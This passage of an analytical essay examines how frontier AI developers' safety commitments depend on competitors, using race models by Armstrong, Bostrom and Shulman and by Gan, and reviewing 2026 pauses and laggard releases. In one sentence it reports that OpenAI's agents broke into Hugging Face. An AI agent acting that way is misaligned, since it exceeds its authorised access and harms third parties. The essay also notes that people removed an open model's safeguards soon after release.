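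- **Careful competitors.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay.

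A laggard could release Anthropic from the first commitment by being close behind, however careful it was. The second commitment depends on how careful laggards are, because one careless laggard would free Anthropic from the duty to match the others. If five competitors were about to have highly capable models, and each had an independent 80% chance (an invented figure) of being able to show that its model was safe, the chance that all five could do so would be 33%.

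Anthropic attributes these changes to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. But Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to defections it expected but had not yet seen.

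### Checking a competitor's safeguards

A company that wants to lower its safeguards because of a competitor has to establish three things, according to Williams and colleagues:

1. The competitor's model has passed a dangerous capability threshold.
2. The competitor lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

A rival's exaggerated publicity and secret safeguards can mislead the company. It may also mistake a different safeguard for a missing one, because two developers can get equally good refusals from different training methods. These mistakes make it easier to justify lowering safeguards, so a company under commercial pressure has a motive to make them. The companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would check these things, or how large an increase in risk would be "meaningful".

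Laboratories don't even have a common measure of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

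Laggards that publish their weights are the easiest to check, as Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 showed, so they are the competitors that leaders could most credibly cite under such a clause. A leader would still have to show that its own change would not add to the risk, and earlier sections gave several reasons why it might.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these clauses could erode safety standards even if every company checked its facts perfectly. In the sudden version, one developer defects and the others quickly lower their safeguards to stay competitive. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage only a little. If a careless laggard's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from stopping 95% to stopping 51% and still keep that promise.

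Restraint can also weaken gradually, through a kind of risk creep, without a dramatic defection. Suppose a company stops 95% of dangerous requests and lowers this by two percentage points each year, always citing a competitor. The share that gets through first rises from 5% to 7%, which might pass as a small change. After five years it is 15%, three times the original.

A leading company has reasons to keep its safeguards even if a laggard drops its own. Customers and talented staff may prefer a developer with a reputation for safety. A company that identified a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection would struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable. These incentives are probably strongest for harms that a court could trace to one company's model.

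### A race in which the lead sets the safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), give a simple model of why a leader might take fewer safety precautions. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

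A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, between 0 and 1, stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

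s ≤ Δ/e

so the most safety the leader can afford is Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. The table shows the lowest chance of disaster for different leads.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster when e = 1 | When e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% |

The leader takes more care when it is further ahead and when it cares less about losing. Adding teams makes disaster more likely, partly because the top two then tend to be closer together.

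A small extension of the model shows what a norm for laggards could achieve. Suppose an agreement or a law stops the laggard from choosing a safety level below 0.3. With a lead of 0.25 and e = 1, the leader can then choose a safety level of 0.55 and still win, so the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 45%. The laggard loses in either case, so its precautions reduce the risk only by allowing the leader to take more precautions.

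It also follows that a laggard usually doesn't affect how safely the leader acts. The leader's choice depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which is usually another leader. If Anthropic is 0.02 ahead of OpenAI and 0.25 ahead of a laggard, only OpenAI affects Anthropic's choice. The laggard starts to matter if the leaders agree to slow down, because it is then the nearest rival outside the agreement.

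In the model, which is deliberately simplified, one race decides everything, the teams don't learn from one another, and safety always slows a team down. In practice, some safety work improves a product, and a leader can lose customers to a laggard without losing the race.

### When rivals don't know who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one case, two teams with e = 1 have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, each does best by choosing safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses safety equal to its lead. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

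Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study races between countries that have different information about each other's capabilities. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), their central question is how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk.

Secrecy can also increase the danger. Suppose a laggard takes no precautions, and its distance behind the leader is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. A leader that knows the distance sets its safety level to match, so the average chance of disaster is 70%. A leader that doesn't know the distance does best by choosing 0.5, but half the time the laggard is close enough to win, which makes disaster certain. The average chance of disaster is then 75%. Publishing test results can reduce the danger if they show that a reckless laggard is further behind than the leader feared, but can increase it if they reveal a close race.

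### How long can a leader pause?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what happens when a leader slows down and a follower does not. The model covers a future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances each month through its own research and through *diffusion*, which here means learning from the leader's progress.

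follower's progress = a + δ × gap

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to copy, so the follower slows down. If G is the gap at the moment the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

u measures progress from diffusion relative to progress from the follower's own research. In the version with accelerating research, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The leader could therefore pause for twice as long as its lead without falling behind.

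Gan calculates the 81%, which nobody has measured, from the six and twelve months, which are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, the same 12 months imply a share of 94% if the leader is four months ahead, or 58% if it is eight months ahead. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. Laggards plausibly get a lot from diffusion, since Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing operations, but this doesn't establish how much.

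### Rules that lower a leader's risk and raise everyone's

Gan then compares several rules for the leader while the follower keeps racing. Under a *risk ceiling*, the leader slows down just enough to keep its risk per month below a limit. Under a *model lag*, its researchers may only use AI models that are a certain number of months old. Considered alone, the leader has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed, 65% under the ceiling and 68% under the model lag. The table includes the follower's risk as well.

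| What the leader does | Global risk | Share starting with the follower | Global risk if the follower also finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Follows the risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Follows the model lag | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Limits research to 5% of its computing power and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |

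The ceiling and the model lag raise the global risk because they slow the leader during the second half of its climb in capability. On the leader's full-speed path, that half takes only about the last three of 18 months but contains three quarters of the danger. When it takes longer, the follower draws close to the leader at a high level of capability, with less safety knowledge, and has more time to cause a catastrophe before the leader finishes. A pause at the start and a steady limit on research avoid most of this problem, so the model doesn't show that restraint by a leader generally backfires.

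The first two columns of figures also depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. In the last column, the follower finishes regardless, and even a 12-month pause by the leader leaves the risk at 94%. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk falls to 62%. The follower's own care can therefore lower the risk substantially, and the leader's restraint can't substitute for it.

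All of these percentages are based on a scenario in which full-speed development is extremely dangerous, and Gan says they are not estimates. If the same climb takes 36 months at full speed, the best pause by the leader alone leaves a global risk of 49%, compared with 29% in the faster scenario.

Gan also considers a verified pause that binds both countries. In one example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries return to the race. Cheating has no advantage over cooperating once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

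But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time a follower needs to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have to work faster as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months the burden of inspection outweighs the benefit of cooperation. If the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research, cooperation is worth more, and this doesn't happen until about 25 months. The exact figures depend on invented values, but a follower that takes safety seriously makes the leader's restraint last longer.

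### What the leaders did in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic made its promises about future safeguards more dependent on what its competitors do. PC Gamer reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by asking what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Yet later that year, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work.

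OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many research projects involving Astra or cyberattacks, until they met a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. OpenAI later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. Anthropic delayed the main training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

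Laggards kept releasing models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause. Z.ai then published the model's weights about ten days after the disclosure. Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in November. If carelessness behind the frontier quickly destroyed the leaders' restraint, this would have been a likely time to see it.

The pauses are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the leaders had strong reasons of their own to pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its newest model might have reached a critical threshold. The pauses also took little of the leaders' advantage. In Gan's model with constant research speeds, a leader six months ahead would lose about 7% of its lead by stopping all its research for two weeks, and about 21% by stopping for six weeks. Neither company stopped everything, so the real loss was probably smaller.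 A six-month pause would be a much harder test of the leaders' restraint.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its suspension as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that companies that take more precautions would not fall behind. OpenAI did not claim a right to lower its own standards in response. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company wants discussions of common standards to cover both open and closed models. Rivals' progress can even be a reason for more care. In August, Pachocki spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar capabilities appearing outside OpenAI.

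No leader is known to have formally invoked one of the 2025 clauses. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't made one. Silence is weaker evidence from a company that made no such promise, or that can interpret a vague threshold in its own favour.

### Is it futile to restrict the leaders' models?

GLM-5.3 also gave critics an argument against withholding models from the public. They can say that if a Chinese company will publish an equally capable model within months, restrictions on American models only inconvenience honest customers. This goes further than the view, expressed in Lawfare, that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors will fail.

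The argument overlooks that delay gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before a laggard catches up. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for about 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In the earlier illustration with invented figures, five months were enough to remove about half the vulnerability of company servers. If the leaders had given everyone unrestricted access because they expected a laggard to catch up, attackers would have had the capability at once.

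Dropping restrictions could also shorten the lag, since laggards could then distil the leaders' best models. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Anyone who argues that restrictions are useless because the lag is short therefore has to consider how much shorter it would be without them.

The argument is stronger for a capability that anyone can already use without safeguards. Once GLM-5.3 was available, an older Claude model's refusal to give the same help protected people less than before, and such refusals can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face had found. A leader could therefore reasonably relax some restrictions on its older models while keeping them on its newest. It would still need to check that attackers couldn't gain by combining its model with the laggard's.

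### Can good practice spread to laggards?

Leaders can also influence laggards. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and eleven other companies followed. In the second half of 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from its training data, and DeepSeek published a risk policy with tiers and an approval committee. All three steps resemble practices the leaders had adopted earlier.

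It is hard to tell how far the leaders' example caused this. Chinese companies also answer to their own government, and foreign customers may ask about security. Z.ai's delay lasted only two weeks, and people removed the model's safeguards soon after release, so the delay did little to reduce the risk from this model. Still, it is some evidence that Z.ai felt it had to justify an open release, and a norm might start that way.

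Another laggard's release could also weaken DeepSeek's precautions in the way that Williams and colleagues fear, even if DeepSeek's policy stays the same. If Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a stronger open-weight model, a DeepSeek model can drop from the L2 tier to L1 and no longer need the ethics committee's approval.

### Pressure or excuse?

A leader under real pressure and a leader looking for an excuse may both say that competitors left them no choice, but they should behave differently. A company under real pressure should be able to name the competitor, show what the competitor's model can do, and explain why the safeguard in question no longer helps. It should relax only that safeguard, and it should support rules that would bind its competitors, since these would remove the pressure.

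Anthropic's rewrite meets some of these tests but not others. Anthropic named no competitor in its policy and admitted that the situation it feared had not arisen, but it kept its existing safeguards and explained the change openly. Under the new policy, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. Anthropic must then also report what it did to encourage regulation. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but think Anthropic has done less to promote regulation than its own reasoning requires.

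They also prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit that it had reached one. Their concern is that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Defection would then spread from one leader to another without a laggard being involved. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which preserves the option but gives outsiders no reason to rely on it.

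The pressure on Anthropic probably comes mainly from its closest rivals. In the October ranking by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI was one point behind Anthropic, while Moonshot was twelve points behind. Laggards take customers from the leaders by charging less, which can make expensive safeguards harder to afford. But a leader that blames Chinese laggards for its decision to move faster should explain why it would have moved more slowly without them, when OpenAI or Google would still have been one release away from catching up.

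This could change quickly if the American leaders agreed to slow down together. Their closest competitor would then be whichever company stayed outside the agreement, and a lag of four months would limit how long the leaders dared to wait.
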